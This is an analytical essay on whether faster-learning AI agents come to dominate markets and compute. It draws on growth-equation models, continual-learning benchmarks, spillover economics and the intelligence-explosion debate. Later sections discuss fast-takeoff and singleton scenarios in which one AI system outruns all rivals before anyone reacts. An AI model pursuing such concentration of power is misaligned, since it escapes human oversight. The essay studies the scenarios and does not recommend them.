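# Increasing returns to learning and the concentration of advantage among AI agents

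## The question and the terms it needs

Increasing returns to learning mean that an agent learns faster the more it already knows. AI agents, which are software systems that carry out tasks with some independence, may differ in how fast they learn. A small difference could compound until one agent holds most of the customers, money and computing power, or it could fade as every agent nears the limit of what there is to learn.

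On the same day, two agents start checking commercial contracts for faulty clauses. Agent A learns 10% faster than agent B. What does each have after ten years?

That depends on how skill accumulates. If both start from zero and gain a fixed amount of skill each year, 10 units for B and 11 for A, A finishes 10% ahead, which matches its advantage in learning speed. If they instead start with equal skill and each year gain a share of the skill they already have, 50% for B and 55% for A, then after ten years B has about 58 times its starting skill and A about 80 times, a lead of 39% that is still growing. But performance may have a limit, since a reviewer can at most find every faulty clause. If both begin by finding none, and each year B closes 50% of its remaining gap to a perfect score while A closes 55%, A leads by five percentage points after one year and by less than a tenth of a point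 after ten.

None of this determines which reviewer has the most clients. If law firms pick a reviewer in the first year, when A is visibly better, and seldom switch, A may still have most of the market in year ten, when no client could tell the two apart.

### Terms

A *domain* is a field of tasks that draw on the same body of knowledge, such as chess, litigation or protein design. *Skill* is how well an agent performs in a domain at a given time, for example the share of faulty clauses that A finds this month. *Accumulated advantage* is the money, computing power, customers and data that an agent has gained through its skill and still holds, such as A's client list.

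*Increasing returns to learning* means that what an agent already knows helps it learn faster. In contract review, for example, an agent that already understood indemnity clauses would need fewer examples to learn the exceptions to them. The *growth exponent*, p, measures this effect in the equation dx/dt = c·x^p, where x is skill, t is time and c sets the overall learning speed. If p = 1, an agent with twice the skill learns twice as fast. *Saturation* means that further learning in a domain adds less and less, and in the limit nothing. For example, a player who knows the whole game of noughts and crosses has nothing left to learn about it.

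An agent may lead because it had a *head start*, meaning that it began earlier or from a higher level but learns at the same speed, as A would if B had started work a year later. Or it may be a *faster learner*, one that gains more skill from the same experience or computing power (a larger c). Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, described two hypothetical students in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. The other practises for only 100 hours and also does very well. The second student is the faster learner, and both men expected that student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks current AI models are like the first student, but even more so.

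*Continual learning* is lasting learning that happens while a system is in use. For example, a client corrects A on Monday, and A does not repeat the mistake on Friday. *Pooling* combines what many copies of one model have learned into a single model, for instance if one model retained what a thousand copies of A had each learned at a different law firm. *Transfer* is improvement in one domain that comes from learning in another, for instance if contract review made A better at tax advice. *Spillover* is knowledge gained by one agent or developer that reaches its rivals, as when B's developer reads a paper about A's training.

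### Three separate questions

People arguing about whether one agent will keep extending its lead over others often confuse three questions: whether skill in a domain has a ceiling, whether a gap in skill closes, and whether a gap in accumulated advantage closes. Answering yes to one of these does not settle the other two.

Whether there is a ceiling depends partly on the measure. An agent cannot find more than 100% of faulty clauses, but the number of contracts it reviews in a day can keep rising for years. A ceiling helps B only if B can get near it within the period that matters.

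A gap in skill can also close without a ceiling, if B's developer copies A's methods faster than A's developer improves them. Whether a gap is closing can depend on whether it is measured as a percentage or in units. If A has 110 units of skill and B has 100, and both grow tenfold, A is still 10% ahead, but the difference has grown from 10 units to 100. Which measure matters depends on the contest. A small lead may be enough to decide a lawsuit, where only one side wins, but even a large lead may not matter to clients who need only adequate work.

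Accumulated advantage can outlast the skill that earned it, as with the law firms that never switched. It can also disappear while the skill gap remains, if B is good enough and cheaper. Advantage can increase skill too, since A can spend its fees on computing power and use that to learn more. A forecast based on skill alone could therefore be too high or too low.

### How current systems learn

Most current AI agents have a large language model at their core. The model is a network whose connections carry numerical weights. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, explains that the model learns when those weights change. Developers change the weights in two main stages before release.

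In pretraining, the model learns to predict enormous quantities of text. Sutskever says the strengths of this stage are that text is plentiful and that nobody has to think hard about which text to include. He also says more pretraining makes a model better at everything, more or less uniformly.

Developers then train the model with reinforcement learning, mostly on tasks with checkable results, such as a mathematical answer or a working program. The model works on a problem, perhaps through many thousands of steps, and a grader scores the solution. Training uses that one score as the signal for every step that led to the solution. Sutskever points out that, in this basic form, the model learns nothing from a long task until it has proposed a solution. A value function would let it learn sooner by estimating partway through how well the attempt is going, much as a chess player who loses a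 piece knows that something went wrong before the game ends. Unlike in pretraining, developers have to choose what to train on, so a model's skill in a domain depends more on where its developer chose to focus.

The weights normally stay fixed once people start using the model, but the context changes. The context is the text the model receives with a request: instructions, documents, earlier messages, and notes from previous jobs. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, stores those notes and adds the relevant ones to the context for later jobs. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) studies a typical arrangement, in which a coding agent uses feedback to revise a written skill, saves it, and retrieves it for later tasks. Notes can also do harm, for example when a rule for repairing one kind of bug is added to the context for a different kind.

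### Why most systems keep little of what they learn in use

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, puts changes to weights and changes to notes into one formula:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ stands for the weights, s for whatever the harness retains, e for new experience, and U for the procedure that turns experience into changes. In most agents now in use, U changes s but not θ. The formula also helps distinguish accumulating knowledge from learning faster, which can be confused in discussions of self-improvement. An agent can accumulate knowledge for years and still learn no faster than it did at the start. Returns increase only if what the agent retains speeds up its next round of learning, either because new knowledge builds on old or because U itself has improved.

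Some researchers would not call note-taking learning. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed, his co-founder at Oak Lab, argue that context changes a model's state but not its weights, where new concepts form. The broader definition, which counts note-taking as learning, seems more useful for studying how advantage is distributed among agents, because an agent can win clients by keeping good notes even if its weights never change.

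The main obstacle to updating a model's weights after every job is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites the weights that held earlier knowledge. Researchers demonstrated it in 1989, and it still affects large language models. Javed says that the naive approach, updating a whole model on one example, degrades everything it knew before. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) adds that constant retraining takes a lot of computation and that developers lack a reliable way to undo a bad update. Gabe Goodhart, an IBM engineer quoted in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, gives a commercial reason as well. He says that customers trust a model that works the same today as it did yesterday, and that a model that kept learning might behave differently for each of them.

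Some systems learn from use. As Javed understands it from outside the company, Cursor, which makes a coding tool, collects data from many users of its autocomplete model and then updates the weights on one large batch. The large batch protects what the model already knows, but no single user can teach it anything specific to them. Narrow industrial models have had more success. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) tested continual learning on Bosch data covering 25 product configurations over five years, and reports cost-related indicators more than 40% lower than with the alternatives. But predicting maintenance needs is a much smaller problem than general office work, so this is weak evidence about language models.

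Early in 2026, Transformer reported a prediction by Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" that year. Benchmarks published since then do not support his prediction, at least for agents that learn through notes and context. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested each system on the same series of problems, both with its memory intact and with a fresh start on each problem. The difference measured how much the system gained from experience. In one series, the agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure table names, and scores higher the fewer exploratory queries it makes. Halfway through, the tables are renamed, which makes some of its knowledge out of date. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history left in context, achieved 25.4% of the improvement available to it across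 six domains. It was also among the simplest systems tested. The same model with a notepad achieved 18.2%. Newer models have since replaced those in the test, and each series had only tens of problems, much less experience than an agent would get from months on a job.

*Continual Learning Exam*, from October, tests newer models on 120 professional tasks. Each task has five assignments, and an agent must pass one to reach the next. The best of 17 setups, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code with the model Opus 5, passed 42.2% of assignments with one try at each, and 47.7% when it could use feedback and try again. The marking is harsh, because a submission must satisfy every item on a checklist that averages 27, and an agent that fails the first assignment scores nothing for the other four. A larger problem is that the experiment included no run with memories wiped between tasks, so the scores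 don't separate the effect of retained experience from the ability an agent has without it.

Both benchmarks left out agents that update their own weights, and there the research is moving:

- The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs causes less forgetting than training on outputs from elsewhere.
- Google's Nested Learning lets parts of a network change at different speeds. Goodhart does not think it resolves forgetting.
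- *Harness-Model Collaboration for Long-Horizon Continual Learning* (2026) describes a system that writes new strategies into notes at once and retrains the weights less often, on selected records.
- *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time* (2026) compares learning in context with learning in weights, and its findings suggest that reinforcement learning can improve how agents use what they have retained.

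Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable". His proposed cure gives each weight its own learned step size, so that most weights barely change with a new example, and keeps adding new random units to the network. Javed concedes that this would require training a new foundation model from scratch. He and Sutton have a company that depends on the method working. As of late 2026, language-model agents retain some of what they learn during use, but unreliably and mostly outside their weights.

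### Who the agents are

So far A and B have been single workers, but the competitors may be something else, such as copies of one model. Copies start out equal because they share weights, and they come to differ only through their notes and experience. If their developer pools that experience, they are effectively no longer rivals.

Models from different developers can differ in learning speed, and so can two agents built on the same model. *Continual Learning Exam* ran six models under each of two harnesses, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw, and the average scores with feedback were 28.2% and 16.8% of assignments, respectively. A firm without its own model might therefore deploy a better agent than a firm that has one.

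Developers can also count as the agents. A company that trains each new model on records of how people used the last one learns continually, even if none of its models does. Developers also hold most of the accumulated advantage, since they collect their AI agents' fees and decide what computing power to buy. Two copies of A may compete for a client as equals, but their developer collects the fee whichever copy is hired.

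### Three views

The conversation between Patel and Sutskever covers the three main views about where this leads. Patel made the case that the best learner comes to dominate, because the company whose model first learns on the job could put a copy into every occupation and combine what the copies learn. Sutskever replied that rivals have so far matched each advance after a while and pushed prices down. They would catch up even sooner if learning levels off within each domain. He also expected many specialists to each hold a field, because once one agent has used vast experience and computing power to learn litigation, for example, latecomers have little reason to start learning it.

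## How growth models decide whether a lead widens or closes

Patel and Sutskever disagree partly about how large the growth exponent p is in the equation

dx/dt = c·x^p

Suppose agent A starts with 2 units of skill and agent B with 1, and c = 1 for both. A then has a head start, but is not a faster learner. These numbers, like the others below, are illustrations and not estimates for any real system. At t = 10 the two agents have reached:

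| p | A's skill | B's skill | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 4.90 | 4.58 | 0.32 | 1.07 |
| 0 | 12 | 11 | 1 | 1.09 |
| 0.5 | 41.1 | 36 | 5.1 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 44,053 | 22,026 | 22,026 | 2 |

If p = 2, both agents' skill grows without bound before t = 10. A has 4 units at t = 0.25, 10 at t = 0.4 and 100 at t = 0.49, and its skill approaches infinity as t approaches 0.5. By then B has reached only 2, the level at which A began.

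To see why p = 1 is the dividing line, divide an agent's speed by its skill. This gives its proportional growth rate, c·x^(p−1). The ratio of A's skill to B's grows at the difference between their two rates:

c·(xA^(p−1) − xB^(p−1))

When p is below 1, the exponent p − 1 is negative, so the more skilled agent has the lower growth rate. At p = 0.5, A's growth rate starts at 0.71 and B's at 1, so the ratio of A's skill to B's falls. At p = 1, both always grow at the same rate. At p = 2, A's growth rate starts at 2 and B's at 1, and the difference between the rates keeps increasing.

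The gap in units grows at c·(xA^p − xB^p), which is positive whenever p is above 0. So for any p between 0 and 1, A moves further ahead in units while B catches up in percentage terms.

The phrase "increasing returns to learning" could describe any agent that learns faster because it knows more, which only requires p to be above 0. But the agent's percentage lead grows only if p is above 1, meaning that doubling its skill more than doubles its speed of learning. Economists usually reserve "increasing returns" for this stronger case. Convincing evidence that what an AI agent knows helps it learn is therefore not enough to show that its percentage lead will grow.

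### Where the exponent comes from

In *Takeoff speed simple asymptotics in a toy model*, the computer scientist Aaron Roth assumes that an AI system doing research on itself works at a speed proportional to its intelligence, and that its intelligence depends on how much research it has accumulated. If intelligence equals accumulated research raised to a power α, then intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its current level raised to the power p, where the growth exponent p = 2 − 1/α.

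When α is one half, doubling intelligence takes four times the research, so p = 0 and intelligence grows linearly. A smarter system does research faster, but diminishing returns exactly cancel the benefit. At α = 1 growth is exponential, and above 1 intelligence reaches infinity in finite time. With logarithmic returns, which diminish much faster, Roth's simulated system had not reached an intelligence of 17 after a million steps.

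Roth concluded that an exponential explosion requires AI design to be one of the rare tasks without diminishing returns, which he thought unlikely. A commenter objected that α = 1 is not an extreme case, because clever tricks often make a system 10% better, whatever its current level, rather than adding a fixed amount. Roth accepted that such gains, which give p = 2 in his model, make strong feedback more plausible.

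*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) sets out a more common derivation, from the economics of ideas. Progress depends on the number of researchers raised to a power λ, which is at most 1 because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. It also depends on existing knowledge raised to a power 1 − β, where β is positive because later ideas are harder to find. Once AI systems do the research, making them more efficient also lets the same computers run more researchers. The exponent becomes p = 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 if λ is larger than β.

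Whether AI research meets that condition is an empirical question, and a small error in the answer can greatly change the prediction. At p = 0.9, A's two-to-one lead shrinks to 1.42 by t = 10, while at p = 1.1, A's skill goes to infinity at t = 9.3. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns that available measurements of intelligence are too rough to determine future behaviour if the true value lies near such a border.

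Progress can also be fast when p is just below 1. At p = 0.999, skill eventually grows like t^1000. The sign of p − 1 determines what happens to the ratio between two agents' skill levels, but it is a poor guide to how fast the world around them is changing.

### A head start is a fixed delay

Two agents with the same c and p follow the same growth curve, and the one with the head start is further along it. B needs 0.83 units of time to reach A's starting level at p = 0.5, 0.69 at p = 1, and 0.5 at p = 2. B stays behind A by that amount of time, whatever happens to the ratio of their levels.

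A's percentage lead over B is the growth that happens during B's delay. If B is a year behind, A is 3% ahead when skill grows by 3% a year, and ten times as skilled as B when it grows tenfold a year. The ratio of A's skill to B's rises only while the percentage growth rate is rising, and it falls if that rate falls.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a toy example, about economies rather than skill. Suppose that B's economy at time t has size e^(t^n), and that A is on the same path but d units of time ahead. The ratio between them is

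e^((t+d)^n − t^n)

At n = 1, growth is exponential and the ratio stays at e^d. At n = 2 with d = 1, the ratio rises from about 20 at t = 1 to about 150 at t = 2, although A is still one unit of time ahead. At n = 0.5, growth decelerates, and the same head start gives a ratio of 1.5 at t = 1 and 1.05 at t = 100.

*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, by the research organisation Forethought, applies this argument to nations after the arrival of human-level AI. Countries that grow at the same exponential rate keep their relative sizes, but if growth keeps accelerating for long enough, the leader could eventually produce more than 99% of world output. Forethought adds that the leading country would have to try hard to make this happen. The acceleration must also last. If it stops after two years, the ratio of the leader's output to the follower's becomes large, then shrinks as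 the follower goes through the same acceleration.

None of this depends on skill becoming infinite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that each round of self-improvement takes time, because the next system has to be designed, trained and tested. If a round can never take less than some minimum time, skill cannot reach infinity by any finite date, however large the gains per round. Reaching infinity would require the rounds to shrink towards zero quickly enough that their total time stays finite. Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. If AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years and then think twice as fast, the next doubling takes one year and the one after it six months, with infinitely many doublings by the end of year four. Chip manufacturing and physical limits would break this pattern well before then.

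But a minimum time per round does not stop A's lead from widening. If p = 2 again and each agent adds the square of its skill in every round, A goes from 2 to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442, while B goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. Neither ever reaches infinity, and B is always exactly one round behind, but after four rounds A is 1,807 times as skilled. Ruling out a literal explosion therefore doesn't show that rivals can keep up.

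### What the units of skill are

All these ratios depend on the scale used for skill, and most scales are conventions. A chess player's Elo rating, for example, is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength. If A is twice as strong as B on the basic measure, A wins about two decisive games for every one it loses, which corresponds to a 120-point lead in Elo. If both double their strength every year, then on the basic measure p = 1 and the ratio stays at 2. In Elo, both gain the same number of points each year, so p = 0, the gap stays at 120 points and the ratio between the ratings moves towards 1. A's chance of beating B stays the same throughout, whichever scale is used.

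*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that AI progress in general can look exponential on one reasonable scale and linear on another. Switching from a measure to its logarithm can change whether growth is accelerating, and so whether a lead is widening in percentage terms, but it does not change whether skill goes to infinity by some date.

As with units and percentages, the right scale is probably the one that rewards depend on, such as the chance of winning a lawsuit. We can't infer who will get the clients from a claim that p is above 1 for "intelligence" if it doesn't specify a scale.

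### When one agent learns faster

Now suppose both agents start at 1, but c is 1.1 for A and 1 for B. At p = 1, the ratio of A's level to B's is e^(0.1t), which is 2.7 at t = 10 and 148 at t = 50, and grows without limit.

When p is below 1, the ratio between the two agents approaches a limit of (cA/cB)^(1/(1−p)). A 10% advantage in learning speed leads to a final ratio of 1.10 at p = 0, 1.21 at p = 0.5 and 2.6 at p = 0.9. At p = 0.99 the limit is about 13,800, which is effectively infinite. A faster learner therefore keeps a permanent percentage lead even when returns diminish, whereas the percentage lead of an agent with only a head start shrinks toward zero.

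The faster learner may also be the one that starts late. If B has a c of 1.1, and A has a c of 1 but begins at 2, B overtakes A at t = 8.3 when p = 0.5 and at t = 6.9 when p = 1. When p = 2, B never overtakes A, because A's skill goes to infinity at t = 0.5 and B's only at t = 0.91. To overtake A at p = 2, B would need a c more than twice A's.

Sutskever's gifted student is a faster learner of this kind. Whether such an AI agent could overtake an established rival depends on p as well as on how fast it learns. If returns are steep, the first agent to reach a moderate level can beat a better learner that arrives later. Otherwise, the better learner eventually wins, though the market may settle before then.

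### Ceilings

Suppose next that no agent can exceed 100 units of skill, and that learning slows as an agent approaches that level:

dx/dt = x·(1 − x/100)

A starts with 2 units and B with 1. At t = 5, A has 75 and B has 60, so the ratio has fallen from 2 to 1.25. At t = 10 both are above 99.5. But the gap in units grows before it closes, from 1 at the start to about 17 shortly after t = 4. An observer at that moment could easily conclude that A's lead would keep growing.

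The pattern is more extreme when growth accelerates before it meets the ceiling. With dx/dt = x²·(1 − x/100) and the same starting levels, the ratio climbs from 2 to about 43 at t = 0.57, then falls to 3.6 by t = 1. By t = 1.1 the two agents are almost level. B is about half a unit of time behind throughout. Predictions that the leader will pull away and that rivals will catch up would each be right for part of the period.

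*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* considers a similar course plausible for AI research. Growth would first speed up as AI takes over more of the work, then settle into a fast exponential because rounds of improvement cannot get any shorter, and finally level off. The essay lists several possible limits: intelligence itself, the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network, the available training data, or some weakness in the system that began the process. Most of these limits are much lower than perfect reasoning.

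Saturation closes the gap between rivals only if they level off at the same point, and two agents may face different limits. If A's developer has training data that B's cannot get, A might level off at 100 and B at 80. The ratio would then settle at 1.25 until B's developer got the data or found a way to do without it.

The choice of scale also matters near a ceiling. Let x be the percentage of contract clauses that an agent judges correctly. At t = 10 in the simpler example, A gets 0.22% wrong and B gets 0.45% wrong. Their accuracy is practically equal, but B makes twice as many mistakes, and A's odds of a correct judgement have stayed at about twice B's throughout. A client for whom a single missed clause could cost a billion dollars might pay much more for A.

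### Spillover

To add spillover, let p = 1 and suppose that, on top of its own learning, B picks up a share s of the gap per unit of time:

dxA/dt = cA·xA

dxB/dt = cB·xB + s·(xA − xB)

If r is the ratio of A's skill to B's, then r grows at the rate cA − cB − s·(r − 1). This is zero when

r = 1 + (cA − cB)/s

With learning speeds of 1.1 for A and 1 for B, and s = 0.1, the ratio settles at 2. If the ratio is above 2, B has more to copy and grows faster than A until the ratio falls back. If it is below 2, A's faster learning raises it. Without spillover, the same difference in learning speed would make the ratio grow without limit.

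However, B never catches up with A unless it learns as fast. Because both keep growing, the gap in units increases without limit. In this model, spillover lets a slower learner grow at the same rate as the leader while remaining at a fixed fraction of the leader's level.

The result depends heavily on p. With p = 2 and equal learning speeds of 1, the ratio falls only while the copying rate s is larger than B's skill. If s is fixed, the ratio starts rising again once B's skill passes it. When growth accelerates, copying must accelerate too to keep the ratio falling.

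Economists have studied the same two forces in human labour markets. Luttmer's *An Assignment Model of Knowledge Diffusion and Income Inequality* (2015) combines random individual discovery, which makes people's productivity diverge, with learning from others, which limits that divergence. Together they produce long-run growth and persistent inequality. In the model, markets assign the quickest students to the teachers with the most productive knowledge, so people do not benefit equally from spillover.

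The value of s can also change. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argued that leaks and spying would decline sharply once AI systems replaced the human staff who know a developer's secrets. If s fell from 0.1 to 0.01 in the example above, the ratio would settle at 11 instead of 2. The comment is speculation about organisations that don't exist yet, but the simple model does have a weakness here, because it treats s as fixed when the leader can influence it and has a strong incentive to lower it.

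### From skill to wealth

The equations so far describe skill. *Learning increases growth and reduces inequality in shared noisy environments* (Kemp and Bettencourt, 2023) connects skill to money with a model in which agents bet repeatedly on uncertain events. Before each event, an agent receives a private signal, then divides all its money among the possible outcomes in proportion to how likely it thinks each one is. Its payout depends on how much it bet on the outcome that occurs.

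The mathematician John Kelly had shown that bets matching the true probabilities make money grow fastest in the long run. Building on this, Kemp and Bettencourt write an agent's long-run growth rate as

growth = information − belief error

The information term measures how much the agent's signal reveals about the event. The error term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the agent's beliefs are from the true probabilities given that signal, and it is zero only when they match. The model treats an agent as more skilled the closer its beliefs are to those probabilities.

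A biased coin makes a simple example. The coin lands heads 80% of the time, and a careless bookmaker pays even odds on both sides. A knows the bias, so it puts 80% of its money on heads and 20% on tails each round. Heads multiplies A's money by 1.6 and tails multiplies it by 0.4. B believes the chance of heads is 60%, so its money is multiplied by 1.2 or 0.8. The growth rates, in bits, are

A: 1 + 0.8·log₂(0.8) + 0.2·log₂(0.2) = 0.278

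B: 1 + 0.8·log₂(0.6) + 0.2·log₂(0.4) = 0.146

where one bit per round would mean doubling every round. After 100 rounds with 80 heads, A has about 235 million times its starting money and B about 25,000 times. Both have done very well, and A is about 9,400 times richer. An agent that overestimated the bias at 95% would do worse than B, with a growth rate of 0.076, because each tail would cost it 90% of its money.

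Now suppose B learns. In Kemp and Bettencourt's model, agents update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and the belief error shrinks as evidence accumulates. If B's error falls to half its initial value after 10 rounds, a third after 20, and so on, then after 100 rounds B's estimate of the bias is above 78%, and A is about 2.7 times richer rather than 9,400 times. However long the game continues, the ratio never gets much above 3.

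Once B knows the coin as well as A does, both grow at 0.278 bits a round, and A stays three times as wealthy as B indefinitely. If B had started learning only after round 100, A would have stayed thousands of times wealthier. In this model, learning closes the gap in skill and stops the gap in wealth from widening in percentage terms, but it doesn't undo the lead A gained in the meantime, so how far behind B stays depends mostly on how soon it learns.

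Kemp and Bettencourt simulated whole populations and found something similar. Learning raised average growth and reduced the spread of wealth relative to its average. It slowed the rise of the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, but did not reverse it. The claim in the paper's title that learning "reduces inequality" is true only by comparison with a population that doesn't learn.

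Several assumptions favour convergence: all agents face the same environment, its probabilities stay fixed, and everyone receives signals of equal quality. Kemp and Bettencourt acknowledge that real people differ in all these respects, and that those with more money often have better opportunities to learn. They also describe a case where agents with better models of the world are encouraged to learn faster, which creates cumulative advantage.

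*Information and Inequality* (Lei, 2019) examines one such departure. In Lei's model, people can buy information about the returns on their investments. Better information makes risky, higher-yielding investments more attractive, so buying information amplifies inequality. Which model fits AI agents better depends on what it costs them to learn. If they gain experience at no extra cost as they work, as B does at the coin table, laggards can catch up in skill. If learning requires large purchases of computing power, richer agents can buy more of it.

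### When the leader can be overtaken

In most of the cases so far, the leader either stayed ahead or ended up level with its rival, and a follower could overtake only by learning faster. In some economic models, a follower can overtake without any difference in ability because the models put a ceiling on each technology rather than on skill in general.

In *Leapfrogging in International Competition* (1993), Elise Brezis, Paul Krugman and Daniel Tsiddon asked why technological leadership sometimes passes from one nation to another. In their model, the leading nation has long experience with the current technology. A new technology is at first no better than the old one is for experienced users, so the leader doesn't adopt it. A lagging nation has less experience to give up, and its lower wages let it compete while it learns. If the new technology turns out to have more potential, the lagging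 nation takes the lead.

Suppose, for example, that AI agent A has 95 units of skill with an old method whose ceiling is 100, and agent B has 20. A new method appears with a ceiling of 300, and beginners start at 40. Only B switches, because switching would double B's skill but cut A's by more than half. If skill with the new method follows dx/dt = x·(1 − x/300), B passes 95 after 1.1 units of time. If A switches only then, it starts at 40, less than half of B's skill.

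If A had switched at once, it would have lost about a third of its normal output for one unit of time, spread over the period before its new skill matched the old. That loss is small compared with the gain from a threefold higher ceiling. So A makes the mistake of waiting only if it is short-sighted, under pressure for immediate results, or unsure that the new method is better. The last of these seems the most realistic, since most new methods turn out not to be better.

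Boyan Jovanovic and Yaw Nyarko (1996), in *Learning by Doing and the Choice of Technology*, reached a related result for a single learner. In their model, each technology limits how productive the learner can become, and a bigger leap to a new technology destroys more of the learner's expertise. Someone can become so skilled with one technology that switching is never worthwhile, and then they stop improving. A less skilled person may keep switching and eventually overtake them.

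Much of this may not apply to AI developers. A human expert has to give up one practice to take up another, and a nation has a limited workforce. A developer can keep a thousand copies of its current model at work while it trains a different one. It still needs computing power and researchers for the new method, and enough confidence in the method to pay for them, but it doesn't have to give up the old skill. This makes overtaking less likely than in the economic models, at least where the leader is rich and watches its rivals.

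Bounded learning does not guarantee that a lagging country catches up. In Alwyn Young's *Learning by Doing and the Dynamic Effects of International Trade* (1991), learning about each good is bounded, but experience with one good carries over to others. Free trade can then slow learning in the less advanced country by leading it to specialise in goods about which there is little left to learn.

### Chance and the single winner

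Luck could also put a follower ahead. Langley's web essay *Godlike Causal Eventuality* describes simulations of two agents, one of which starts with 10% more capability. Langley added random shocks that multiply or shrink an agent's capability, and ran 300 trials at each size of shock. The initial leader always won when shocks were very small, but won 58% of the time with medium shocks and 47% with the largest, which is about chance. One agent became completely dominant in every trial. The essay concludes that noise affects which agent becomes the dominant one, or "singleton", but never whether there is one. Langley's *Singleton Attractor* (May 2026), an unreviewed paper, corrects the claim that noise never prevents a single winner.

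The growth rule explains more of the original result than the noise does. If p is above 1, an agent that gets ahead by luck also grows faster from then on, so its lead tends to become permanent. A model that assumes this and leaves out ceilings and spillover will almost inevitably produce a single winner.

Even p = 1 produces a winner in every trial if each trial runs until one agent holds 99% of the combined total. With equal learning speeds and independent shocks, the logarithm of the ratio between the agents follows a random walk, which eventually crosses any threshold. If the agents start level and each receives shocks of about 10% per period, reaching 99% takes roughly a thousand periods on average. If the trials continued past that point, the loser would sometimes recover.

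With enough spillover, an agent that gets ahead by luck gives the other more to copy, so the ratio between them keeps returning towards its settling point. A shared ceiling has a similar effect once both agents are near it. We would expect a simulation with neither of these, or with versions too weak to matter, to produce complete dominance in every trial, at every level of noise. That result is therefore poor evidence about real AI agents until someone shows that they also lack spillover and a shared ceiling.

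## The view that the best learner comes to dominate

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the first well-known version of this view in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine, which could design an even better one. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would unquestionably happen.

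Good wrote about machines leaving humans behind. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) also considers whether one machine would leave other machines behind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks how much thinking power an AI system gains when it uses its thinking to improve itself, for example by finding better algorithms or getting more computers. He calls this the return on cognitive reinvestment.

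### Returns on reinvested thought

Yudkowsky illustrates the idea with the first nuclear reactor, which physicists started in Chicago in 1942. A chain reaction grows if k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, is above 1, and dies out if k is below 1. The Chicago reactor ran at k = 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow only because a few of the neutrons came out after a delay. If the neutrons released at once had produced the same k on their own, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of growth therefore depends on the wait between rounds as well as the return per round.

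He then describes three possible values of k for AI:

- If k is below 1, self-improvement fizzles out. Suppose an AI's gain is the natural logarithm of the work it puts in. A thousand units of work gain it 6.908 units. If it adds those to the original thousand and tries again, it gains 6.915, and further rounds make almost no difference.
- If k is slightly above 1, AI speeds up the growth of the whole economy, but no single system contributes more than a small part of the progress.
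- If k is far above 1 and the waits are short, one system could go from modest ability to far beyond human ability before anyone else reacts.

A constant k above 1 corresponds to p = 1 in the growth equation, so two agents with the same k and the same waits would keep the same ratio of skill however fast they grew. A leader can pull away in percentage terms only if its k is higher than its rivals' or if k rises with skill. Yudkowsky expects the first successful AI to have an algorithm that nobody else has and to progress faster as it improves.

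Yudkowsky's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection did not need ten times as long for each new improvement in our ancestors' brains, even though it works by blind trial and error. An AI might face a problem of the same difficulty, but its own intelligence would set how fast it worked through the problem. He thinks evolution got a linear or slightly better return on its cumulative effort. In Roth's toy model, a linear return (α = 1) gives exponential growth, while α = 1.5 gives p = 1.33, which is enough for a head start to become a widening percentage lead.

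This evidence is thin because it comes from one lineage and nobody has a scale that could show one ancestor was twice as intelligent as another. Yudkowsky concedes that the returns are hard to quantify, and that problems hard for evolution may be easy for engineers and vice versa. Still, the evolutionary record counts against the claim that every small gain in intelligence takes an exponentially larger brain, since human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzees'.

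He also argues that there is plenty of room above human level, because people reason badly in many known ways and there's no obvious reason why progress should become much harder just past that level. An AI also wouldn't have to wait for new chip factories, since it could rewrite its own code or rent more computers. Short waits matter a great deal when gains compound. A gain of 0.1% an hour comes to about 6,300-fold in a year, far more than an investment that returns 100-fold after a year.

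### Six reasons to expect large insights

In June 2011 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson at the trading firm Jane Street. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) includes the transcript. Both thought machines would eventually do most of the world's thinking, but they disagreed about whether one small team's AI could outgrow everyone else's.

In *Debating Yudkowsky*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson wrote that whether the best learner comes to dominate depends on whether large, powerful insights into how to think in general, rather than about particular topics, remain undiscovered. An AI built on such an insight might find the next one sooner than all other teams combined, and within weeks know more than the rest of the world. Chip speed does not count as such an insight, because every team's AI would have it. Hanson listed six reasons Yudkowsky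 had given for expecting such insights, and answered each.

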